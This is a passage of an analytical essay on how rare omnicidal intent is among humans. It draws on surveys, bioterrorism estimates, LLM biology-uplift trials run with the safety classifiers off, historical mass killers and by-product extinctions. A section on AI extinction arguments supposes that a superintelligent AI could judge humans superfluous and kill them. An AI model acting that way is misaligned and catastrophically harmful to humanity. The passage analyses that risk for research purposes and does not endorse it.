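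Researchers try to filter out careless respondents with attention checks. Schubert and colleagues excluded 27 of 210 recruits in one study, 50 of 1,301 in another and 139 of 994 in a third (between 4 and 14 per cent) for failing such a check or not finishing. A filter would have to be almost perfect to leave fewer careless respondents than omnicidal ones.

Combining questions, as Althaus and colleagues do, helps more. If a careless respondent has a one-in-three chance of picking the extreme answer each time, only one in 27 will pick it three times in a row. Random clicking is therefore unlikely to explain a result of 11 per cent or more, though this calculation leaves out people who agree with whatever they read. But a survey of 1,000 people could not detect something that occurs in one person in 10 million, however many questions it asked.

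### Counting attempts

Attempts are better evidence of intention than answers to questions, because they take time and risk prison. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how often individuals would try to start an epidemic. It counts anyone who spends at least a month's effort on it in a given year.

Righetti's starting points give very different rates. From the known cases of terrorists who sought unconventional weapons, he judges that about two people with science degrees in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year. His second benchmark is plots by Americans to assassinate their president, at roughly 0.1 per million. A panel of experts and practised forecasters gave answers up to 100 per million, though he suspects some of them misunderstood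 the question. He settles on 0.3 per million a year for biologists with a laboratory doctorate, 0.03 for people with a science degree and 0.01 for others, with uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way.

Public records probably miss many cases. They contain about one incident involving the plant poison ricin every three years in the United States, while some of the specialists Righetti interviewed estimated that more than ten people a year intend to use it. His estimates, however, concern any epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Many of the people who would try to cause one would not want to kill everyone, so an omnicidal rate based on his figures would have to be lower.

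### From a wish to an event

A wish has to survive a long series of practical obstacles before it harms anyone. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of this to find out whether biological attacks are more likely to come from many weak actors or a few strong ones. In the model, an actor must pass each of *N* steps between the intention and the event, and failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve: close to zero for actors with little power, then rising steeply, then levelling off near certainty. Power itself follows a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and very strong ones extremely rare. For actors with a given amount of power, then,

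risk ∝ number of such actors × (chance of passing one step)^*N*.

The more steps an attack requires, the greater the advantage of strong actors over weak ones. If a weak actor has a 10 per cent chance of success at each step and a strong one has 90 per cent, nine weak actors are as dangerous as one strong actor when there is only one step. With six steps, the weak actor succeeds once in a million attempts and the strong one slightly more than half the time, so it takes about 530,000 weak actors to equal one strong one. Sandberg and Nelson therefore find that if an attack did occur, the likely perpetrator would be powerful, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one reduces the chance of success the most.

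The model can be combined with a guess about how common the wish is. All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from a world population of eight billion. Suppose that one person in 10 million would work to end humanity. That is 800 people alive today. Suppose the project has six steps: staying committed for years, finding a method that could work, getting the money and skills, making the method function, avoiding the police, and reaching every last human being. Give an ordinary person a 10 per cent chance at each, which is absurdly generous for the last. The expected number of successes is

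800 × 0.1⁶ = 0.0008,

or a little under one in a thousand for the whole group.

The calculation can also include 10,000 people with great power, such as heads of government and directors of large laboratories, each assumed to have a 90 per cent chance of success at each step. If the wish is as rare among them as among everyone else, the expected number who have it is 0.001.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, ordinary people | Expected successes, powerful people |
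|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.000008 | 0.0004 |

With three steps, the 10,000 powerful people contribute very little of the total risk. With six, they contribute about two fifths, and with eight, nearly all of it, although they make up fewer than one in 500,000 people.

Righetti's estimates for epidemics show a similar pattern with less arbitrary inputs. He counts about 150,000 biologists with the relevant doctorates and well over 200 million other people with a science degree or comparable resources. The biologists are much more likely to succeed, and he thinks they are more likely to try, so he puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35 per cent from the biologists and 0.15 per cent from everyone else in his count.

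Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make success look too unlikely, because the steps are not independent. Righetti points out that a surgeon who has just performed ten successful operations is probably a good surgeon, so the eleventh is more likely to succeed than the average for all surgeons suggests. Likewise, someone who gets through the first four steps of a plan is no longer typical of the 800. It may also be wrong to apply the average rate of the wish to powerful people, as the example does, because the motives that bring someone to high office may go with wanting a living population to rule.

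Nelson still argues that lone attackers get too much attention. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". That is sensible advice for preventing a catastrophe, but it helps less in finding people who want extinction, because few states or organised groups would press Torres's doomsday button.

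### What a run of zeros can establish

Nobody has ended humanity so far. Statisticians have a quick way of turning a run of zeros like this into an upper limit. Suppose that an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases. The probability that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events, set

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

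For small *p* the left-hand side is close to e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If a drug has harmed none of 300 patients, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is no higher than one in 100.

For the 117 billion people who have ever been born, the rule gives an upper limit of about one in 39 billion. That looks like overwhelming reassurance, but the event it concerns is causing extinction, and almost none of those people had any means of doing so. A medieval farmer who hated the whole human race adds a zero to the count just as a contented one does. (There is also a problem of survivorship, since nobody would be around to record a one.)

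If the event is instead a determined attempt at extinction, *n* shrinks to the number of people whose aims are on record, which is unknown. Suppose it is 10 million, and none of them made such an attempt. The upper limit is then three in 10 million, so the record would be compatible with as many as 2,400 such people alive now, three times the number assumed in the worked example.

The most relevant group is the people who had the means. Perhaps 50 political leaders have controlled nuclear arsenals, depending on which states and officials one counts, and none of them tried to use one to kill everybody. On the numbers alone, up to about 6 per cent of such leaders, or one in 17, could be willing to end humanity, and there would still be a 5 per cent chance of the record we have. Counting only American presidents and Soviet or Russian leaders, whose arsenals have been by far the largest, leaves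 about two dozen people and raises that upper limit to roughly 12 per cent.

Almost everyone believes the real figure is lower, but their confidence comes from what they know about politicians, and the count adds very little to it. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and these are not, because a handful of states chose their leaders in similar ways.

Even 50 may be too many. Harry Truman had only a few bombs in 1945. A full exchange between the largest arsenals could kill a large part of humanity, through the explosions and any famine that followed, yet leave survivors in places far from the targets. If so, no leader has ever had the means to kill every human, *n* is zero, and the rule of three does not apply.

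### When the tools get easier

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". The term covers more than omnicidal actors, and would include Aum Shinrikyo, whose members expected to survive. Bostrom argues that among billions of people with varied motives, there will always be at least a few such actors, so our safety depends on what they can do.

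He illustrates this by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that a bomb would need rare materials and a large industry. Had it needed only some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the ingredients from everyone. In the worked example, a technology like this would reduce the number of steps. With six steps, the chance that any of the 800 people succeeds is less than one in a thousand. If only one step remained, 80 of them would be expected to succeed.

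How worrying this is depends on whether attacks have been rare through a lack of motive or a lack of means. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. By contrast, almost all the experts Righetti consulted thought that the motive to start an epidemic is currently exceptionally rare, though several considered an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

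As long as the tools are difficult, both views predict very few attacks, so the low number of attacks doesn't show which is right. The two causes also affect each other. People seldom devote a year to something they expect to fail, so easier tools would produce more attempts as well as more successes. When Righetti considers AI systems that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, he allows for this by doubling the rate at which non-specialists would try.

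*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the best public evidence on whether AI already gives novices this sort of help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the production of a virus. All had the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that this comparison has little statistical power. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

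The advantage is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models answered 4.16 times as accurately as those with only the internet. The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that text can't supply, but bad advice may also have contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which is a reason not to rely on the 2025 result for long, although novices would still have to make that advice work in the laboratory.

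The difference between 1.4 and 4 grows along the chain because the improvements at each step multiply. If AI made three of the six steps in the worked example 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.0008 to about 0.002. If it made them four times as likely, the number would rise to 0.05.

Righetti's scenario assumes that, in a trial, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus. The models of mid-2025 gave novices far less help than that. He estimates that if later systems gave that much help, and could help with planning too, the number of people able to carry out an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 980,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. His central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, which would make it one of the worst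 crimes in history but leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive.

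## Single-minded people whose goal was not extinction

If the paperclip maximiser has had a human counterpart, it was most likely one of the people responsible for the largest mass killings. People who gave up nearly everything for a good cause might also qualify.

### What drove the worst mass killings

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by the same researchers as the punishment survey, presents a dataset of mass violence since 1800. It lists 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, with a combined toll of 266 million. The ten worst killed 181 million, or about 18 million each on average, while the other 106 averaged about 800,000. An explanation of those ten events would therefore account for most of the deaths.

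Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. They judge it a major driver of eight of the ten, meaning that it was at least one of the handful of most important causes. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the Second World War, and the killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between states.

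They also calculated that fanatical actors caused 174 million deaths, or 69 per cent of the 253 million in this second analysis. That is lower than the full total of 266 million because, according to a footnote, the second analysis covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths.

| Deaths attributed to | Number | Total used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten worst events | 181 million | 266 million | 68% |
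| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 253 million | 69% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 253 million | 60% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 253 million | 16% |

The totalitarian and fanatical categories overlap, since totalitarian regimes account for 138 million of the 174 million deaths caused by fanatics. Fanatical and non-fanatical cases together make up only 85 per cent of the deaths, so the remaining 39 million presumably come from cases that fitted neither label.

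The results depend on what counts as an atrocity. The dataset is meant to cover intentional killing, because intended deaths reveal more about what people want. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which Stalin appears to have made worse on purpose, but leaves out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and those in British India (25 to 30 million). For three events of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the records are too poor to separate deaths by violence from deaths by hunger and disease, so the dataset counts them all. Althaus and colleagues also split the Second World War into three events. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical cases from eight to seven.

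They did the classification themselves and say they aren't historians. Other scholars' work supports the general picture, but not the precision. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) estimates that between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since the start of the twentieth century. That range is too wide for the difference between 68 and 69 per cent to be meaningful.

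*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) covers almost the same period and finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. Eswaran models atrocities as a way of acquiring territory, with loyalty to one's own group adding to the motive. People who kill for territory expect somebody to live on it afterwards.

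### Whether fanatics maximise

A death toll measures how much harm people did, not whether they pursued one goal to the exclusion of everything else. Althaus and colleagues make that separate claim about fanatics in a passage on "extreme optimization". They argue that most people are satisficers, who settle for a result that is good enough, compromise, trade and do what is convenient, while fanatics are more likely to maximise and would ultimately want to rearrange "every atom in the universe" to suit their ideology.

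Part of the argument is that moral wants grow with the available resources in a way that selfish wants do not. A selfish person with unlimited technology might be content with a galaxy or two, but someone who believes that the whole universe must obey the true doctrine would want all of it. The other part comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that conscience opposes greed, lust and revenge, but a fanatic's conscience approves of the project, so "fanaticism has nothing to oppose it".

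This is a good account of how a person's goal could come to have no upper limit, but it is less convincing about how such a person would search for means. Fanatics are ready to lie and kill, which gives them options that other people refuse to consider, but their certainty prevents them from seriously examining any plan that assumes their doctrine is wrong. Althaus and colleagues report that Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". They add that fanatical regimes that succeeded in developing advanced weapons, such as the Soviet atomic bomb, often did so by letting people set doctrine aside and think practically in the fields that mattered for power.

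The passage is mostly a forecast of what fanatics would do with far more power than anyone has had, and its wording is suitably cautious ("more likely", "perhaps"). Many members of a movement are conformists or careerists, so its leaders are a better test than its size, which doesn't show how many maximisers it contains.

### Hitler

Adolf Hitler pursued a fixed goal for two decades. He set out his racial theory and an explicit case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power. Killing Jews was more to him than a means of winning the war. In the early summer of 1944, with Germany retreating in the east and the Allies landing in France, his regime still used trains and guards to deport more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks, most of them to Auschwitz.

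Hitler also wanted conquest, glory and monumental buildings. In early 1945 he was still spending hours in his bunker studying an architect's model of Linz, the Austrian city he planned to rebuild. Historians disagree about whether he wanted only an empire in eastern Europe or saw it as a step towards world domination.

Hitler could be flexible about means. He made a pact with Stalin, his ideological enemy, and kept it for almost two years. In August 1941, after public protests that included sermons by a Catholic bishop, he halted the gassing of disabled people in Germany, although doctors went on killing patients less visibly. Neither compromise shows that he wasn't an extreme optimiser, because an extreme optimiser would also wait when waiting served its goal. His decision to be at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States at the same time is harder to reconcile with choosing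 means carefully.

However far Hitler's ambitions went, they could not have included human extinction. His racial empire needed a ruling race whose children would inherit the land, and his plans for the east also relied on forced labour. He would have rejected any bargain that let the Jews of Europe live, but he could have agreed to let some part of humanity survive without giving up any of his aims.

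Hitler came closest to giving up on his own people in March 1945, when he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and supplies. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, he said that the Germans had proved the weaker nation and that there was no need to preserve what they would need to survive. Speer and many local officials largely failed to carry out the order. Six weeks later, Hitler dictated a testament that named a new government and bound it to uphold the racial laws, so he still had successors in mind. He killed himself the next day, with Soviet troops a few streets away. It took several armies to stop him, and there is little reason to think he would have stopped on his own.

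### Genghis Khan

A dataset that begins in 1800 leaves out earlier conquerors, some of whom killed on a comparable scale without much ideology. Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206 and spent his remaining two decades at war. He seems to have believed that heaven had granted him the right to rule, so that anyone who resisted him was a rebel. But his empire tolerated most religions and did not divide people into the saved and the damned.

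Genghis Khan was better than Hitler at finding ways to achieve his goals. He promoted men for ability rather than birth, adopted a script from the Uyghurs, and recruited Chinese engineers when his horsemen met walled cities. He was also willing to trade. He invaded Central Asia and Persia after merchants he had sent there were massacred and an envoy sent to demand redress was killed.

Genghis Khan's son Tolui massacred the inhabitants of Nishapur, in Persia, in 1221, after an arrow from the city's walls killed one of Genghis's sons-in-law. The reported toll of 1,747,000 is implausibly large for a medieval city, which is a reason to be cautious about all such figures. Elsewhere the Mongols commonly spared towns that surrendered, and even in towns they destroyed, they often spared the craftsmen and took them away to work.

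Conquerors want living subjects because they can tax them. According to the official Chinese history of the dynasty, around 1230, under Genghis Khan's son and successor Ögedei, some Mongols argued that the people of northern China were useless and that the land would be better as pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai answered that taxing those people could bring in half a million ounces of silver a year, besides silk and grain. Ögedei let him try, and was delighted with the revenue. As in the paperclip story, people were occupying land that somebody could use for another purpose, and nobody needed to hate them to suggest removing them. They survived because they were worth more alive, without anyone conceding that killing them would be wrong.

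Of the three properties of an extreme optimiser, Genghis Khan had the search for means and perhaps the open-ended goal. He lacked narrowness, since he wanted a dynasty, revenue and a long life as well as victories. In his later years he summoned the Daoist master Qiu Chuji across Asia, hoping for a medicine that would prolong his life, and took it well when Qiu told him there was none. He chose Ögedei as heir partly to keep his sons from fighting one another. He died in 1227, during a campaign against the Tangut kingdom in what is now north-western China. The expansion continued until quarrels over the succession split the empire and its armies began to lose.

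### Malevolent leaders

Personality may also explain such rulers. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann define malevolence by four traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others), narcissism, psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits strongly. They worry most about malevolent people with enough self-control to plan, since an impulsive sadist is more likely to end up in prison than in government. Malevolent rulers could endanger humanity by starting wars, wrecking cooperation between states, or misusing advanced technology.

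In their later work, Althaus and colleagues distinguish malevolence from fanaticism. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but had no ideology, and many fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere conviction. Malevolent people are usually self-centred, whereas fanatics will often die for their cause. However, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always seem to be both malevolent and fanatical.

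Stalin never took a personality test, and a biographer who already knows about the purges will easily find signs of cruelty in his youth. Even if the diagnosis is right, malevolent traits remove restraints on how a ruler treats people but are a poor basis for an extinction-level goal, because they all involve other people. A narcissist wants admirers, a manipulator wants someone to use, and a sadist needs living victims.

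### People who gave nearly everything to one moral aim

If moral conviction can give people limitless goals, it should sometimes do so in kind people. *Strangers Drowning* (2015), by the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar, profiles people who try to live as ethically as they can. Their goals are open-ended because, however much they give, there is always another stranger in need.

One of them is Julia Wise, an American social worker. She and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, gave away about half their income. Small purchases used to torment her because the money could have helped somebody poorer, so the couple began deciding in advance how much to donate and treating the rest as theirs to spend. She had also thought that having a child would take too much away from others, but the prospect of never being a mother made her miserable, and she eventually had a daughter.

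Others pursued a single cause further. Sue and Hector Badeau had two children and adopted twenty more, many of them with disabilities or fatal illnesses, before they stopped. Baba Amte, an Indian lawyer, founded a community for people with leprosy on wild land in central India and took his wife and infant sons to live there, despite the disease and the dangerous animals. He comes closest to giving no weight to anything but his cause, yet even he took up another in old age, when he moved away to join the protests against dams on the Narmada river.

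Most of these people reached a point where they weighed a spouse, a child or their own unhappiness against the cause. They also accepted limits on how they pursued it. Wise gave away her own money and did not embezzle anyone else's, although stolen money would have bought just as much medicine. To an agent that cared only about the number of lives saved, the only difference would be the risk of getting caught. MacFarquhar chose people who made good portraits and were willing to talk to her, so her book can't show how common such people are. It does show that a demanding moral goal can govern most of a person's life without turning them into a maximiser.

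### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest case of people deliberately pursuing an extinction and succeeding. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Vaccinating everybody proved impractical in many places, so health workers increasingly searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

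This was a narrow goal, pursued through an intensive search that included a cash reward for anyone who reported a genuine case. The organisation was single-minded, but the people who worked for it had families and careers, and could go home.

The smallpox programme also had a rule for when to stop. The WHO certified a country as free of smallpox only after at least two years of searching without finding a new case. That could never give complete certainty, so an agent like Bostrom's paperclip counter would have kept looking for ever. The WHO stopped because it had other diseases to deal with. The virus itself still exists, since laboratories in the United States and Russia hold samples, partly for research.

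Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication because it infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection. Even so, thousands of people with the support of nearly every government needed more than a decade to wipe it out. Anyone trying to exterminate humanity would face people who can hide, plan and fight back.

### Extinction as a by-product

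Far more often, people have wiped out species without intending to. The biodiversity panel IPBES counted at least 680 vertebrate species that humans had driven to extinction since 1500 (*Global Assessment Report*, 2019). Hunters, farmers and sailors did most of this while feeding themselves or making a living.

Steller's sea cow is a well-documented example. It was a huge, slow relative of the manatee that grazed on kelp around the Commander Islands, off the coast of Kamchatka. Europeans first came across it in 1741, when a Russian expedition was shipwrecked there and the naturalist Georg Wilhelm Steller described the animal. Fur traders followed, looking for sea otters, and killed sea cows for meat. The species was extinct by 1768.

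Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley reconstructed the hunt in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (2006), using the expeditions' records and what biologists know about the breeding of dugongs, a living relative. They estimated that the hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Much of the killing was wasteful. Small bands of men with pre-industrial tools were enough to wipe out the species, though they wanted only food and otter skins.

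No hunter had to be an extreme optimiser for the sea cows to go extinct. Each had a modest goal and many other wants, but valued sea cows only as food, and together the hunters drove the species extinct. This matters more to the argument from the human record than the scarcity of people who want to kill everyone, because it shows that the absence of murderous goals does little to protect creatures when nobody is looking after their survival.

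People have done similar things to other people. Leopold II wanted revenue from the Congo, above all from rubber, and his agents' methods of extracting it killed millions of Congolese, even though he needed them as workers. The Great Leap Forward is a purer case of mass death as a by-product, because Mao wanted more grain and steel, and his policies for producing them starved about 30 million people. The atrocity dataset leaves that famine out because nobody intended it. That makes sense in a study of what fanatics want, but it removes one of the human cases that most resemble a paperclip maximiser. In both places the harm eventually forced a change of course. Belgium took the Congo away from Leopold after an international campaign, and the Chinese leadership abandoned the Leap.

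Many writers on AI argue that a more intelligent machine might exterminate humans, as humans have exterminated many less intelligent species. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, objects that superior intelligence is not the main factor in extinctions. It cites the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread, diversified and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The essay adds that humans are the only species known to have exterminated a less intelligent one.

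That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that clever species routinely exterminate stupid ones. It does little to refute the by-product argument, and partly supports it, because plants had no goals. If they could cause a mass extinction by altering the conditions that others lived in, then the harm depends on how much an organism can change its surroundings, not on whether it intends harm. Intelligence matters as one source of that ability. The fur traders were no cleverer than people who had lived beside large animals for centuries, but they had inherited ships, iron tools and a distant market for fur.

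Richards and colleagues make a better argument about mechanisms. One species can exterminate another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Writing shortly after a much-publicised statement on extinction risk in May 2023, they argued that none of these applied to AI at the time. AI systems could not hunt people, people controlled AI's effect on the climate, and people supplied the electricity, chips and raw materials that AI ran on. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this dependence and keep humanity alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

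The sea cow counts against that last step, since the fur traders depended on its meat to get through the winter and exterminated it anyway. A single, far-sighted system might manage its supplies better than traders who could not control one another, but people would then be safe only while they remained useful. The people of northern China were in much the same position around 1230, when their safety depended on the tax they could pay. Richards and colleagues acknowledge the risk. If mining, power generation, chip-making and shipping all ran without human labour, they write, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They expect such an economy to take a long time to develop, with many points at which people could intervene.

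## Psychological limits on pursuing one goal

Even the most single-minded people in the record wanted other things. Hitler had his model of Linz, Genghis Khan hoped for a longer life, and Julia Wise wanted a child. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have offered explanations of why people find it hard to care about only one thing. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others, and all describe limits that can fail.

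### Wants that weaken

A desire usually weakens as a person satisfies it, which frees them to pursue others. This is called satiation, and neuroscientists understand it best in the case of hunger. In the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. Steven Byrnes, who describes these neurons in a comment under his post *Social drives 2* (2025), adds that the hunger neurons increase pain tolerance and the fullness neurons increase sex drive. Eating therefore makes another goal more attractive as well as ending the search for food.

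People can also tire of one food while still wanting another. In an experiment that Barbara Rolls and colleagues published in 1981, people ate about a third more when their sandwiches came with four different fillings than when every sandwich was the same.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone has 100 hours to divide among work, friends and music, and gives these wants weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the value of time is logarithmic, each extra hour adds less than the one before, and the person wants to make

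0.5 ln(*w*) + 0.3 ln(*f*) + 0.2 ln(*m*)

as large as possible, where *w*, *f* and *m* are the hours for work, friends and music and add up to 100. One more hour of work is worth about 0.5/*w*. At the best division, another hour must be worth the same in all three uses, because otherwise moving an hour from one to another would improve the total. So

0.5/*w* = 0.3/*f* = 0.2/*m*,

and the person spends 50 hours on work, 30 on friends and 20 on music.

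Now suppose value is linear, so the total is 0.5*w* + 0.3*f* + 0.2*m*. The hundredth hour of work is worth as much as the first, and more than an hour of anything else, so the person works all 100 hours. They would do the same if the weights were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even though they would then care almost equally about all three.

Between these extremes, the value of *x* hours might grow as the square root of *x*, or as *x* to the power of 0.9. The best division then looks like this:

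| Value of *x* hours grows as | Work | Friends | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *x* | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| √*x* | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| *x*^0.9 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| *x* | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a power of 0.9, doubling the hours gives only 1.87 times the value, but returns diminish so slowly that the person still hardly ever leaves work. Wants have to weaken quite steeply as they are met to produce a balanced life.

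The returns to money, at least, seem to diminish. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that well-being among some 33,000 employed Americans rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with a similar improvement. He found no income beyond which more money stopped mattering. He compared how different people felt, which is only indirect evidence about how one person divides their time.

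Satiation prevents single-mindedness only when an agent has several wants. Someone who cared about nothing except work would spend all 100 hours on it even if its value grew only logarithmically, because they would have nothing else to switch to. Diminishing returns also don't limit how much an agent wants in total. Given a million hours, or a million acres, the balanced person in the first row would still use all of them.

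Some human desires are also hard to satisfy, such as the desire to advance a moral cause or gain status. Status depends on rank, so a rich person can still feel poor beside someone richer.

### Approval from other people

Byrnes thinks social drives do much more than satiation to keep people from being ruthless. He thinks the main one is Approval Reward, a hypothesised innate reward for being approved of by others, or imagining it. "Reward" here means a brain signal that makes the thought or action just before it seem worth repeating. He set out a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and described the everyday effects of Approval Reward in two later posts, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*.

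The process starts when one person notices another. Say that Zoe turns and looks at Adam. Innate detectors in Adam's brainstem respond to her face, and for a fraction of a second his brain disregards his own bodily feelings and registers the feelings that he associates with Zoe. His reaction then depends on whether his brain is treating her as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter matters to him, which shows up as a brief burst of physiological arousal. Leaving out a good deal of detail,

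reward ≈ friend (+) or enemy (−) × arousal × Zoe's apparent pleasure.

Nothing in this formula concerns Zoe's opinion of Adam. It would make him want his friends to be happy in general, an effect that Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. But Byrnes argues that the circuit fires most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about Adam. His brain therefore learns to seek situations in which Zoe is pleased *with him*. (If she is an enemy the sign flips, and her displeasure feels good.)

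The next step extends the reward to people who are absent. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. The brain learns which thoughts accompany its reaction to a spider, and those thoughts can then set off the reaction on their own, so closing one's eyes does not fully cure the fear. In the same way, Adam can get a faint version of Zoe's approval by imagining how he would look to her. Byrnes suspects that some people do this very often, mostly without noticing (his guess is 10,000 times a day), and he thinks that pride consists largely of such moments.

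An imagined observer can influence behaviour even when discovery is impossible. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the fear. He expects the influence to be small in some cases, and gives reasons why people confident of escaping detection may still break the rules.

Approval Reward would also solve a puzzle about long plans. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward can have taught her to take the class. A distant future reward is not much help either. If her brain valued a reward just 1 per cent less for each day of delay, a reward 15 years away would count for

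0.99^5475 ≈ 10⁻²⁴

of its full value, which is practically nothing. Byrnes proposes that something about the class must feel good now, and that this is almost always the admiration of other people, real or imagined. Someone saving for a car is in the same position. They give up small pleasures but feel proud of their progress, and probably tell their friends about it.

The same mechanism works against plans that other people would find abhorrent. Someone who set out to end humanity would face years of study and fund-raising, just as a medical student does, but thinking of their friends' reactions would make each step feel worse. Byrnes gives a much milder example, "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. He says that people who first hear of it tend to assume the donor really wants the salary and status. They find it hard to believe that anyone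 would follow a plan that others frown on purely for its distant results.

Earning to give has since become more common, and Byrnes thinks this is probably because a community now admires it. This weakens the case for social approval as a safeguard, since any group that admires a terrible plan can supply the daily encouragement that the rest of society withholds. Aum Shinrikyo's members supported one another for years, while James Lee and Eric Harris had little or no such support and carried out one attack each. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but this is the one Byrnes's account would predict.

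Disapproval can also fail to register. According to *Social drives 2*, this happens when people

- don't think about the person who disapproves,
- think about them in a way that doesn't engage the social instincts,
- see them as an enemy,
- see them as unimportant, or
- wrongly believe that they approve.

Because disapproval hurts, people have a motive to create these situations, for instance by dropping old friends and finding new ones who approve of their behaviour. *Social drives 1* describes a similar problem with sympathy. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about somebody's suffering is often to look away, or to decide that they deserve it.

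### What neuroscience adds

Approval Reward is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the general picture of a brain with innate rewards and learning systems, but he calls his specific proposals about social instincts "much more new and speculative" and expects them to be oversimplified at best. To his knowledge, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy. The most recent version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint. His views are still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers that very little of it was still worth reading.

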